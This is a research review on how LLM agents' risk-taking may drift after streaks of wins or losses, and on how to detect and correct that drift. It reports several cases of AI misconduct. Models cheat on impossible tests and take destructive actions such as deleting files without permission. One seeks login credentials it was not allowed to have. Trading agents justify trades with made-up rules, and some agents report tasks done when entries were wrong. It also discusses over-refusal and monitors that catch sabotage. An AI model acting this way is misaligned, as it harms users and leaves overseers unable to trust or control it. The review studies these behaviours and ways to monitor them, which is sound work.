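Research on emotion-like states comes closer to linking past results with behaviour, at least for failures. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

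Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how the model responded to programming tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, activity along the "desperate" direction started low, rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheating solution had passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less.

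A later model shows the same rise over a much longer run of failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a session in which a tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. "Frustrated" activity peaked early, while "desperate" activity rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds.

This is good evidence that repeated failure can change behaviour through an emotion-like state, because real failures raise the activity and steering changes the behaviour. It is weaker evidence of a drift in risk appetite, because a model with an impossible task may cheat only because nothing else will work, and these experiments didn't include a gamble with known odds. The activity also fell as soon as the tests passed, so the change may not last.

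Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a persistent mood. The directions reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text. But a model also processes earlier text in its context, so a long record of failures could recreate the same state at each new decision. This effect would last as long as the record stayed in the context.

An emotion-like state can also leave a trace in a model without changing the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had seven open models write about visits to two imaginary zones. They then had the models process the finished text again, steering them towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the models to choose between the zones. Five of the seven clearly leaned towards a zone they had processed in a positive state and away from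 one they had processed in a negative state, although the text was the same in every condition. The difference lay in the calculations that a model stores as it reads so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each new word.

The state in this experiment came from steering, not from winning or losing. The models also expected a person who had never visited either zone to share their preference, so the preference looks more like an opinion about the zone than a mood that would spread to other choices.

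### From success to carelessness

The system card for Mythos Preview also contains a surprising result about positive emotions. Anthropic's researchers collected real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there.

Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion activity was also higher just before destructive actions than at similar points where the model stopped to think. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that a more unpleasant emotional state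 cut the probability of a safety risk by 53% compared with a neutral one.

If a run of successes produces positive emotion-like states, the agent may deliberate less and overlook a danger it would otherwise have noticed. It would then be missing the risk rather than being more willing to take it.

No study seems to show that real success streaks activate these directions. The closest evidence in the system card comes from one session in which the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. A feature that responds to phrases like "jackpot" became more active as the model made progress. Berg and Kaiser also describe work by Han and colleagues (2026), who built directions from rewarded and punished runs of a neutral task. These directions lined up with positive and negative emotions, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected behaviour such as backtracking.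 These findings make the first half of the route more plausible, but they don't show that a model becomes careless after ten successes.

Another reason for doubt is that "peaceful" and "relaxed" are calm emotions, while winning might produce something closer to excitement or pride. The effects of calm also vary. It reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while these similar states increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and behaviours differed, but they suggest that a losing streak could make an agent more willing to cheat on a test and less likely to delete someone's files.

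Strengthening a direction doesn't always produce more of the matching behaviour. In the credentials session, Anthropic steered the model along a direction for unsafe and risky code. Steering away from it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. So even if a streak activated a direction, we couldn't assume that a longer streak would change behaviour further in the same way.

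### What models say about feelings

Emotions that appear only in the prompt seem to have less effect on gambling. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had models imagine an emotional scene and then choose cards from four decks 100 times. Two decks paid more at first but lost money in the long run. On average, the emotion did not significantly change the models' choices, though anger made some combinations of model and agent design less sensitive to penalties. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) steered a very small model and found that changing its choices in a similar game took four times the steering strength needed to change its descriptions.

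In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked whether the feelings that models report can explain their choices. Nine chat models rated how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They also chose between gambles and sure amounts. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses. People doing the same task rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

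The choices didn't follow these ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. An even chance of winning £6 or losing £12 loses £3 on average. If Gemini chose by its ratings, it would still accept this gamble, because the average feeling would be positive, at about (50 − 26) / 2 = +12. But when a gamble had a lower expected value than the sure amount, Gemini took it at most 10% of the time.

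Marks and Vollberg also built a mathematical model of choice from each language model's ratings of its own feelings. It did not reliably explain the choices better than a model based on money alone. The one partial exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings. In that case, the feelings-based model beat a money-based model fitted to all the runs together, but not one fitted to each run separately. In a second study, about share prices, the feelings-based model's advantage could have been due to chance.

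These results are evidence against the idea that a model's reported feelings guide its bets, but they aren't conclusive. A choice always involves comparing outcomes, and when the models could compare outcomes while rating them, most of the difference between gains and losses disappeared from the ratings too. The models also rated imagined results rather than a streak of their own. Because the ratings are text and don't measure internal activity, an emotion-like state could still influence a bet without showing up in them.

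## How can drift be detected?

A team can test whether past results change an agent's risk appetite by giving copies of the agent different records of wins and losses and comparing the risks they take. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, but nobody seems to have combined them to measure risk appetite. If an agent is already in use, the team can chart how much it stakes over time to detect a change in its behaviour, but they still need an experiment to find the cause.

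### Why ordinary logs mislead

Drift is hard to detect just by counting how often agents in a set of logs took risks after failures and after successes. Better agents succeed more often and harder tasks produce more failures, so the two groups of decisions can differ in agent ability and task difficulty as well as in the previous outcome.

Suppose an agent does two-step tasks, half of them easy and half hard. The first step fails in 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. On the second step, the agent takes a risky action in 5% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, regardless of how the first step went. Risky actions will follow 17.5% of failures but only 10.4% of successes, because most failures come from hard tasks. The agent will appear to chase losses, even though the result of the first step doesn't affect what it does on the second.

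Random assignment solves this. If a coin flip decides which record a copy sees, hard tasks will be about equally common in both groups.

### Running a history swap

A team could run the swap like this:

1. Pause the agent just before a decision, and save its context, memory files, account and anything else it can read or change.
2. Make several copies. Give each one, at random, a winning record, a losing record or neutral text of the same length.
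3. Change only the recorded outcomes. Keep the balance, task, options and earlier actions the same.
4. Put the same gambles to every copy, with the odds stated, along with some decisions from the agent's real job.
5. Compare the copies' certainty equivalents and how often they choose a risky action.
6. Delete the copies, so that the test doesn't enter the working agent's record.

Wins and losses change an agent's balance, so keeping the balance equal takes an extra step. If an agent starts with $100 and bets $10 at even money, five wins leave it with $150 and five losses with $50. The owner could reset both accounts to $100, but people react differently to a loss once they have settled it, and agents might too. The owner could instead change only the order of the results. Five wins followed by five losses and five losses followed by five wins both end at $100, and if the bets are independent,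 both give the same evidence about the odds. This isolates the effect of the latest run but can't detect a reaction to the overall score, so it makes sense to use both methods.

*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the change of order. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, records of 24 past choices among four ways of collecting data, each with a score. When they attached the scores to different choices, about 81% of Astra's decisions changed. When they moved each choice together with its score within the record, no decisions changed. Astra always picked the option with the best average score, unlike the older models that followed the latest result. This is some evidence against a streak effect in Astra, though the options weren't gambles. Order did matter when a memory system kept only the newest entries, because it determined which results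 were kept.

The closest trial of a full swap comes from Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents partway through tasks in a simulation of everyday apps, just after a change to a database. They then varied whether the record reported success or failure and, separately, whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the task:

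| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Database lacks the change | 28% | 45% |
| Database contains the change | 49% | 38% |

A report of success helped only when it was true. In tasks where the change added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If the entry had been a purchase, an observer might have mistaken this for loss chasing, when the agent was only repeating a step that seemed to have failed. The invented outcomes in a history swap should therefore match everything the agent can check.

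A team also needs to check that its copies match the original. Pakhomov and colleagues ran the same scripted actions in five restored copies and one live run, and all six ended identically in each of the 220 states they tested. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) provides open-source software for a related task, rerunning an agent from a chosen step and comparing the spread of outcomes.

### What to compare

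Certainty equivalents are the most direct measure, but Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. They also tested only 50-50 gambles, so a team worried about rare disasters should add gambles with a small chance of a large loss.

When a test uses decisions from the agent's job, the team should define a risky action before looking at any answers. The team could adapt the checks in *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures how a saved memory changes an agent's next action. It looks at whether the agent uses a different tool, changes details such as the destination, or skips or reorders steps. In a risk test, these changes could be switching to an untested supplier, placing a larger order with the usual one, or skipping an approval. *DriftGuard* measures later consequences separately, because a different action isn't necessarily worse.

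Some agents' choices vary so much from run to run that a different choice is weak evidence of drift. Xu and colleagues correct for this by measuring how often runs with different records disagree, then subtracting how often runs with the same record disagree. If an erratic agent, like the Qwen traders that Barton and colleagues replayed, made different choices 94% of the time with different records and 92% of the time with the same record, the record would account for only 2 percentage points.

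### Ruling out other explanations

Telling an agent the exact odds prevents learning from being mistaken for drift, but in real work nobody knows them. The team can instead ask the agent to estimate its chance of success before each decision, as Barkan and colleagues did. Being asked might make the agent more careful, so it would be sensible to leave the question out for half of the agent's copies.

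Some models' estimates vary too much for a single one to be reliable. Sun and colleagues gave six models the same drone-flying conditions 30 times each. The standard deviation of Qwen3-Max's danger ratings was 52% of their average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating every time. A team checking a model like Qwen3-Max for drift should average several estimates.

The neutral record controls for length, but it can also affect the results. Pakhomov and colleagues' neutral note changed the results on one benchmark by less than half a point, but in the simulated apps, a neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by about 7 points. Copies with the original record are therefore worth including too.

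A test that finds no drift is convincing only if it could have found some. To check this, a team can include a change that ought to alter the agent's decision. In one example from *DailySafe* (2026), a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Across 60 such cases, Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the user's plan 3% of the time when the danger was present and 73% when the earlier message removed it. If a team's agent ignored a change like that, we could learn little about its risk appetite from its failure to react to wins and losses.

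### Separating the record from everything else

A regression can estimate the effect of the record while accounting for the balance, the time and the agent's beliefs. If P is the chance of a risky action, a suitable form is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + wW + lL + c log(B) + dt + eq.

W is 1 for a winning record and 0 otherwise. L is 1 for a losing record and 0 otherwise, so both are 0 for a neutral record. B is the balance, t is the number of decisions so far, and q is the agent's stated chance of success. The constant a can differ between tasks. A value of 0.46 for w would mean that a winning record raises a 10% chance of a risky action to 15%.

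Wins and losses need separate terms because an agent might become bolder after both. A single term for wins minus losses would then show no effect.

The record can change the stated chance q, so a regression that omits q estimates the record's whole effect, including what the agent learned. Adding q leaves the part of the effect that stated beliefs don't explain, which is closer to drift. But if q is noisy, adding it removes too little of the learning, and the rest will look like a change in risk appetite.

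The same regression can run on ordinary logs, with recent wins and losses in place of W and L, but it often can't separate their effects from the effect of the balance. If every bet is $10 at even money, for example, the balance is the starting sum plus $10 for each win and minus $10 for each loss. Deposits and withdrawals unrelated to the results would make the effects easier to separate, as would bets of varying size. Even then, the regression can account only for recorded differences between tasks, so the random swap is better evidence.

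### How many trials?

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in risky actions from 10% to 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. The approximate number of trials for each record is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives

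n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Testing winning, losing and neutral records would take about 2,040 trials in total. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only 196 trials per record, close to the 201 given in a table from MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, titled *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*. Changes in rare actions take many more trials to detect. If an agent deletes something without permission in 1% of runs, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,700 trials per record.

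These figures assume independent trials. Ten repeats of one task give less information than ten different tasks, because they share the same difficulty. The team should therefore give every task to copies of the agent with each kind of record, and treat the task as the unit when calculating margins of error, as Pakhomov and colleagues did.

The cost depends mostly on how long each trial runs. Nakayashiki paid $543 for about 124,000 short requests. At that rate, 2,040 requests would cost about $9. Pakhomov and colleagues let agents continue whole tasks and capped the cost at $6 per run on one benchmark. At that limit, 2,040 runs would cost about $12,000.

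### Charting a live agent

A history swap tests an agent at one moment. To watch it between tests, a team can use a cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to catch small but persistent changes. After each bet, the team calculates

S = max(0, previous S + stake share − baseline − slack).

The baseline is the agent's normal stake share, and the slack is how far above it a bet can go without adding to S. Suppose the baseline is 10%, the slack is 2 points and the alarm sounds when S reaches 15:

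| Bet | Stake share | Above baseline plus slack | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16% | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 17% | +5 | 11 |
| 5 | 18% | +6 | 17 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth bet. A simple rule against staking more than 20% would have missed this rise. The team can detect growing timidity with a second chart that adds up how far the stakes fall below the baseline.

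Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the slack to half the shift one wants to detect, so a slack of 2 percentage points suits a rise from 10% to 14%. The alarm level then depends on how many false alarms the team can accept. The usual measure is the average run length, which the software company SAS describes as the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real shift.

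We can estimate both for this chart with a standard approximation, which assumes that the agent's stakes vary independently and follow a normal distribution:

| Normal variation in stake share (standard deviation) | Average bets before a false alarm | Average bets to detect a rise to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | More than 10 million | 8 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 8 |
| 4 points | 260 | 8 |
| 5 points | 74 | 7 |

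Settings that work extremely well for a steady agent can be useless for an erratic one. Real agents may also have stretches of high or low stakes for harmless reasons, which would cause more false alarms than the table shows.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied this kind of chart to a different problem, finding where a language model's text starts to contain invented facts. Adding up the evidence across tokens (pieces of words) caught the start 4.5 tokens sooner than judging each token separately, at the same rate of false alarms.

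### When conditions really change

An alarm shows that the agent's stakes have risen, which could be entirely reasonable. The bets may simply have become more favourable.

Losses can also trigger the alarm even if the agent never changes its bet. An agent that starts with $100, always bets $10 and loses five times in a row will stake 10%, 11.1%, 12.5%, 14.3%, 16.7% and then 20% of its balance. S reaches 15.5 at the sixth bet. The owner may well want to know that a fifth of the money is now at risk, even though the bet is still $10.

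One way to avoid many false alarms is to use the regression to predict each stake from the balance, the instructions and the agent's estimate of the odds, and to chart only the difference between the actual and predicted stakes. But this can hide overconfidence. If an agent overestimates its odds because its memories exaggerate its past success, a huge bet will look normal because the prediction relies on the agent's own estimate. The team should therefore also compare the agent's estimates with its actual success rate.

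Another remedy is to keep updating the baseline, but the chart can then miss slow drift. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that shared answers to questions, some of whose answers changed over time. With a fixed baseline, the chart kept raising alarms even though the agents were only learning. With a baseline that followed the last 200 rounds, it caught an agent that took no more than 10 rounds to turn to sabotage, but mostly missed one that took 800. An agent whose stake share rises by 1 point every 100 bets would go undetected in the same way. Its average share over the last 200 bets is always about 1 point below its current share, which is within the slack, so it could go from 10% to 20% in 1,000 bets without an alarm.

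*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a better idea, though for a different problem. When one model grades another's work, a fall in scores could come from a change in either model. Li has the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, and only a change in the grader can affect those marks. In all 60 runs, this detected a switch to a new version of the grader without attributing the change to the other model.

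Fixed gambles with stated odds could do the same for risk appetite. The team would regularly put them to a temporary copy of the working agent and to a fresh copy with no record, telling both that they have the same balance. If the agent's stakes on the job have risen, the answers suggest where to look:

| Copy of the working agent | Fresh copy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | New conditions, or new beliefs about the job |
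| Bolder | Unchanged | Something in the agent's context or memory |
| Bolder | Bolder | A change to the underlying model |

The first case is less conclusive than it looks, because an agent might become bolder at work without changing its answers about tokens. In the second case, a history swap can show whether the drift comes from the wins and losses or from something else in the record, such as a new instruction.

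Regular testing causes false alarms if the team treats every look as a new test. Li found that a common method, which repeats a 5% significance test on recent data after every observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li uses a test that works like a series of bets, starting with $1, against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

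Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this kind of continuous monitoring should become standard for deployed models. Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. For a trading agent, the team could limit new bets while running the swap.

### Asking the agent, or looking inside it

An agent's stated chance of success can help detect drift, since it predicted most decisions to accept or decline work in the contract experiment. But the estimates were too high, so they are better for predicting whether an agent will accept work than for judging whether it should. Broader self-reports are less useful, since models' ratings of how wins and losses feel did not reliably explain their choices between gambles.

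Monitors that look for changes in an agent's general character have also had little testing. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes one for working agents, but its developers tested it on synthetic examples and had not yet followed real users over time.

Readings of a model's internal activity might reveal a change before it affects a bet, but they are currently too weak to establish whether an agent has drifted. In the slot-machine experiments by Lee and colleagues, these readings explained only a small part of the variation in stakes. The link between internal activity and risky behaviour also differed between games, so a team would have to build and test a new readout for each job. Many owners can't do this because they use models whose internal activity only the developer can see.

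## What corrects the drift, and at what cost?

The most dependable remedies are limits enforced by a program outside the model, because they hold however the agent reacts to past wins and losses. No study seems to have shown that any remedy removes a drift in risk appetite, though two sets of experiments come close. Lee and colleagues changed the betting rules and instructions in their slot-machine games, but they mainly compared bankruptcies, which depend on more than how a model reacts to a streak. Nakayashiki changed how models write lessons after a chance failure, but measured which tool they chose rather than how much they risked. For the other remedies, we have to infer the effect on how agents react to streaks from experiments about something else.

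### Limits outside the model

The simplest limit is to stake a fixed share of the balance. Suppose two agents each have $100 and lose four even-money bets in a row. One always stakes 10% of its balance. The other starts at $10 and doubles its stake after each loss, so that a single win would recover all its losses.

| Bet | Stake at a fixed 10% | Balance after losing | Stake when doubling | Balance after losing |
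|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $90.00 | $10 | $90 |
| 2 | $9.00 | $81.00 | $20 | $70 |
| 3 | $8.10 | $72.90 | $40 | $30 |
| 4 | $7.29 | $65.61 | $80 | Can't cover the bet |

The doubling agent looks successful most of the time. If the bets are fair coin flips, it has a 7 in 8 chance of winning one of its first three bets and finishing $10 ahead, and a 1 in 8 chance of losing all three and finishing $70 behind. Its average gain is zero, but the frequent small wins make the rare large loss easy to miss.

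A fixed share prevents the agent from betting more when it has good reason to. Suppose the owner sets the share at 10%, the Kelly stake for a 55% chance of winning, and the agent correctly learns that its chance is 60%. The Kelly stake is now 20%. After 100 bets with 60 wins, $100 grows to about $450 at the 10% share and about $750 at 20%. The owner could recover some of the lost growth by reviewing the share once a month, say, instead of after every result. Lee and colleagues found that LLaMA went broke far less often when it chose its bet only once, which gives this idea some support.

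A cap is looser than a fixed share and protects less. With all five additions in the prompt, three commercial models that chose their own bets went broke in 2% to 16% of slot-machine games with a $10 cap, and in 40% to 62% with a $70 cap. A dollar cap also gets weaker as an agent loses, since $10 is 10% of $100 but a third of $30. Capping bets as a share of the balance avoids this.

A separate program should enforce the limit on trade size, rather than the prompt. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run before the launch of the team's first trading fleet. One instruction let agents allocate "up to 33%" to a coin, and some agents treated this maximum as a target and kept trading to get back to it. In the live fleet, a separate program rejected any trade above the user's maximum size, and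 agents could not withdraw money or change their own settings. All the agents traded under the same kind of checks, so we can't tell how much the checks prevented. Users could also set the maximum as high as 100%, which effectively removed the limit.

An owner can require approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. This should help whether success has made the agent careless or failure has made it desperate, but nobody seems to have tested it in either case. Approval takes time and the approver's attention. A bolder agent could also avoid review unintentionally by placing more orders that are each below the limit. If orders above $1,000 need approval, five orders of $900 would go through, so the limit should apply to the total over a period as well as to each order.

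### What the trading fleets tried

Agents in the second fleet mostly decided for themselves when to close a position. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' results with a mechanical rule that closes a position once the price has moved 2% against it or 4% in its favour. The rule earned 0.39 percentage points more per position, or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

About 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without them, the rule still improved results by about 17 basis points. But it only reduced the losses. Even the best of the 16 exit rules tested lost about 10 basis points per position on average, though the margin of error includes a small profit.

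The comparison appears to be a recalculation from past prices. Most of the trades also used pretend money and always got the current market price, whereas an automatic sale in a real crash might get a much worse one. The rule also depends on working software. During one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exits, so Barton and colleagues recommend opening a position and setting its exit in a single step.

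A mechanical exit should also counter the disposition effect, because the exit price is set before the agent has a gain or loss to react to. This is an inference, since Barton and colleagues measured returns, not reactions to earlier results.

Requiring agents to state a trade's risk didn't make them more cautious. Barton and colleagues told them to calculate, before trading, how far the price could move before a liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and sized their positions no differently when they did. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The statement probably didn't cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to make it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Leverage in this fleet came largely from users' settings,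 so the same requirement might have more effect on an agent that sets its own leverage.

### Editing the record

An owner could instead remove the losses from the agent's context. This can backfire when a failure has left something behind in the world, as Pakhomov and colleagues showed in November 2026. Besides the everyday-apps experiment described earlier, they used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up each entry. They took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong entry, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from four versions of the record. The wrong entry was still in the grid each time. The table shows how many of the next three missing or wrong entries ended up correct:

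| What the record showed | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original history, including the mistake | 50% |
| The original history and a neutral note | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the mistake and the correct entry | 66% |
| A history rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the unedited one, even though the rewritten one contained the right answer. They may have taken that entry to be finished and not gone back to it, but this would explain at most part of the decline, because nearly two thirds of it fell on other entries.

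The result for the truthful note probably overstates the effect of honesty alone, because the note also gave the correct value. In a separate run, a note containing only the correct value kept about 70% of the gain, while a note that flagged the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. An owner often doesn't know the correct value. The problem seems to be common, though. In the runs that supplied these tasks, agents declared 1,074 tasks done, and 393 of those contained a wrong entry that the agent's own record showed as successfully saved.

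These experiments dealt with mistakes rather than streaks of wins or losses, but a trading agent faces a similar danger. If a summary leaves out a losing position that is still open, the agent won't know what risk it is carrying. Wang and colleagues found that deleting failed actions helped an agent with household tasks, but the failed actions they inserted had left the house unchanged, so the record was still accurate without them. A sensible rule would be to cut a loss from the record only if all that remains of it is a smaller balance.

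When bets are independent and the odds are constant, a summary can omit the order of the results without losing any evidence about the odds. Suppose an agent started with no opinion about the odds, won 30 of 50 bets, and lost the last five. The summary "30 wins, 20 losses" omits the losing run but gives the same estimate as the full record (31/52, or about 60%) and the same Kelly stake (19%). Wiping the record would return the estimate to 50% and reduce the stake to zero.

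If the odds can change, the last five losses might be the first sign that they have, and the summary would hide that sign. The counts should come from the bank or the exchange, because agents tend to overstate their own success.

Starting a fresh session for every job clears any streak from the context, unless a saved lesson brings it back, but the agent also loses what it has learned. The customer-service agent that Tablan and colleagues tested succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it, which gives some idea of how much performance the agent could lose.

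Another option is to keep the record and change how the prompt describes it. In tests before the first fleet's launch, agents justified 57% of their sales with rules they had made up, such as "Rule A". Barton and colleagues removed legal-sounding wording, told the agents that earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented rules. The share fell to 3%. They made these changes together, so we don't know how much of the drop came from describing earlier decisions as context.

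The improvement may not have lasted either. In their later paper, Barton and colleagues report fabrication in 13% of the first fleet's live trades, falling to 6% over three weeks. The rate was 41% to 54% for its decisions not to trade. The two papers may count fabrication differently, but a fix that works in testing may not hold in use.

### Instructions

Telling agents to maximise expected value reduced bankruptcies in the slot-machine games, where the best choice was to stop. The same instruction could be ruinous when the bets are favourable, because the agent would stake everything every time, like the all-in bettor in Ferguson's example. Telling agents to stake the Kelly share would avoid this, but nobody seems to have tested whether they follow that instruction after a run of losses.

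Warnings can easily make an agent too cautious. In one version of the first fleet's prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and 3% of the agents' explanations mentioned fees. When Barton and colleagues moved it to the first paragraph, 74% did. In their tests, fees became the leading reason for about a third of the decisions not to trade. They cut that share to below 10% by putting the fee next to the typical daily price move of 10% to 50%, which made the fee look small. A prompt that opens with a warning about chasing losses might similarly lead an agent to turn down good bets.

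### Steering

Owners with access to a model's weights could change its risk appetite directly. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9B in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had the model make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one, so the gambles the model preferred most remained the longest. From these choices, they estimated how strongly the model preferred each gamble, then found the direction in its internal activity that best predicted those preferences.

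Adding this direction made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often. The tests used four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. A direction built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect. This fits the findings of Lee et al. and Kocielnik et al. that directions built from a model's own choices changed its behaviour most reliably.

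Zhu and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the same four choices, so the effect would probably be smaller on others. Steering also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, and when steered towards risk, the model played down the danger in what it wrote. Steering may therefore distort an agent's estimate of danger as well as its willingness to take risks.

The model was shown no earlier results, so the method remains untested on streaks. A constant push wouldn't remove the drift anyway. If an agent stakes 10% after wins and 15% after losses, a push that lowers every stake by 5 points gives 5% and 10%, so the agent risks less overall but still stakes 5 points more after losing. To cancel the drift, the push would have to change with the agent's record of wins and losses, and somebody would first have to measure how much that record affects the stakes. Training a model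 to be more cautious in general has the same limitation.

### Training

Some developers may be making models more cautious without intending to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, compared 50 language models and found that those with better safety rankings tended to be more risk averse. The link was weak. In the two main tests, safety ranking and risk aversion shared only 8% to 9% of their variation.

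Their stronger evidence comes from five models that they trained further on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. Mistral-7B changed the most. They gave it $10 and offered a bet with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a 67% chance of losing the stake. The model bet $5.65 on average before the training and $1.05 afterwards. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so betting less lowered the model's expected winnings. When prompted to love risk, the trained model bet nothing.

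Ouyang and colleagues also had Mistral read companies' earnings calls and forecast their investment spending on a scale from −1 to 1. Training the model for all three qualities cut its average forecast from 0.124 to 0.001, and the forecasts no longer clearly predicted what the companies spent. Training for only one quality made the forecasts more informative, so the damage came from too much training.

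This result may not generalise. The estimate comes from five models, and GPT-4o, which already had high ethics scores, barely changed. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, so the training may have damaged abilities unrelated to risk-taking. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the newest models, which have presumably had much more alignment training, were mostly close to risk neutral.

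Du (2025), in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, reports a training method that directly targets loss chasing, but the paper is too poorly documented to rely on. It doesn't describe the training data, give the number of test questions or provide code. The reported reduction in loss chasing is 24.3% in the abstract but 52.4% in the results section. One formula also seems wrong, because it counts a model as overconfident when its confidence exceeds 1 divided by the true uncertainty. That can't happen if both range from 0 to 1, yet the paper reports overconfidence for every model in the comparison.

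The method would also have a drawback if it worked. Du proposes lowering a model's tolerance for risk in proportion to its recent error rate. That makes sense if the errors show that the model is bad at the task, but if they were bad luck, the rule would replace one drift with another by making the agent timid after losses.

### Checking for overcorrection

Refusals are an easy drawback to miss, because an agent that refuses to bet records no losses. After their training, the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested declined to state a risk level so often that the researchers raised the number of trials from 100 to 500. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused in the token gambles, so current models can do this too. Teams should therefore count refusals and unfinished work alongside losses.

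The team could check whether a remedy overcorrects by running the history swap with and without it, once with stated odds and once with unknown odds. With stated odds, a good remedy makes the stakes after wins and after losses about the same. With unknown odds, it should leave most of the gap in place, because past results are evidence about the odds. A fixed 20% share would pass the first test and fail the second, so it suits a job with stable, well-known odds much better than one where the agent is still learning them.
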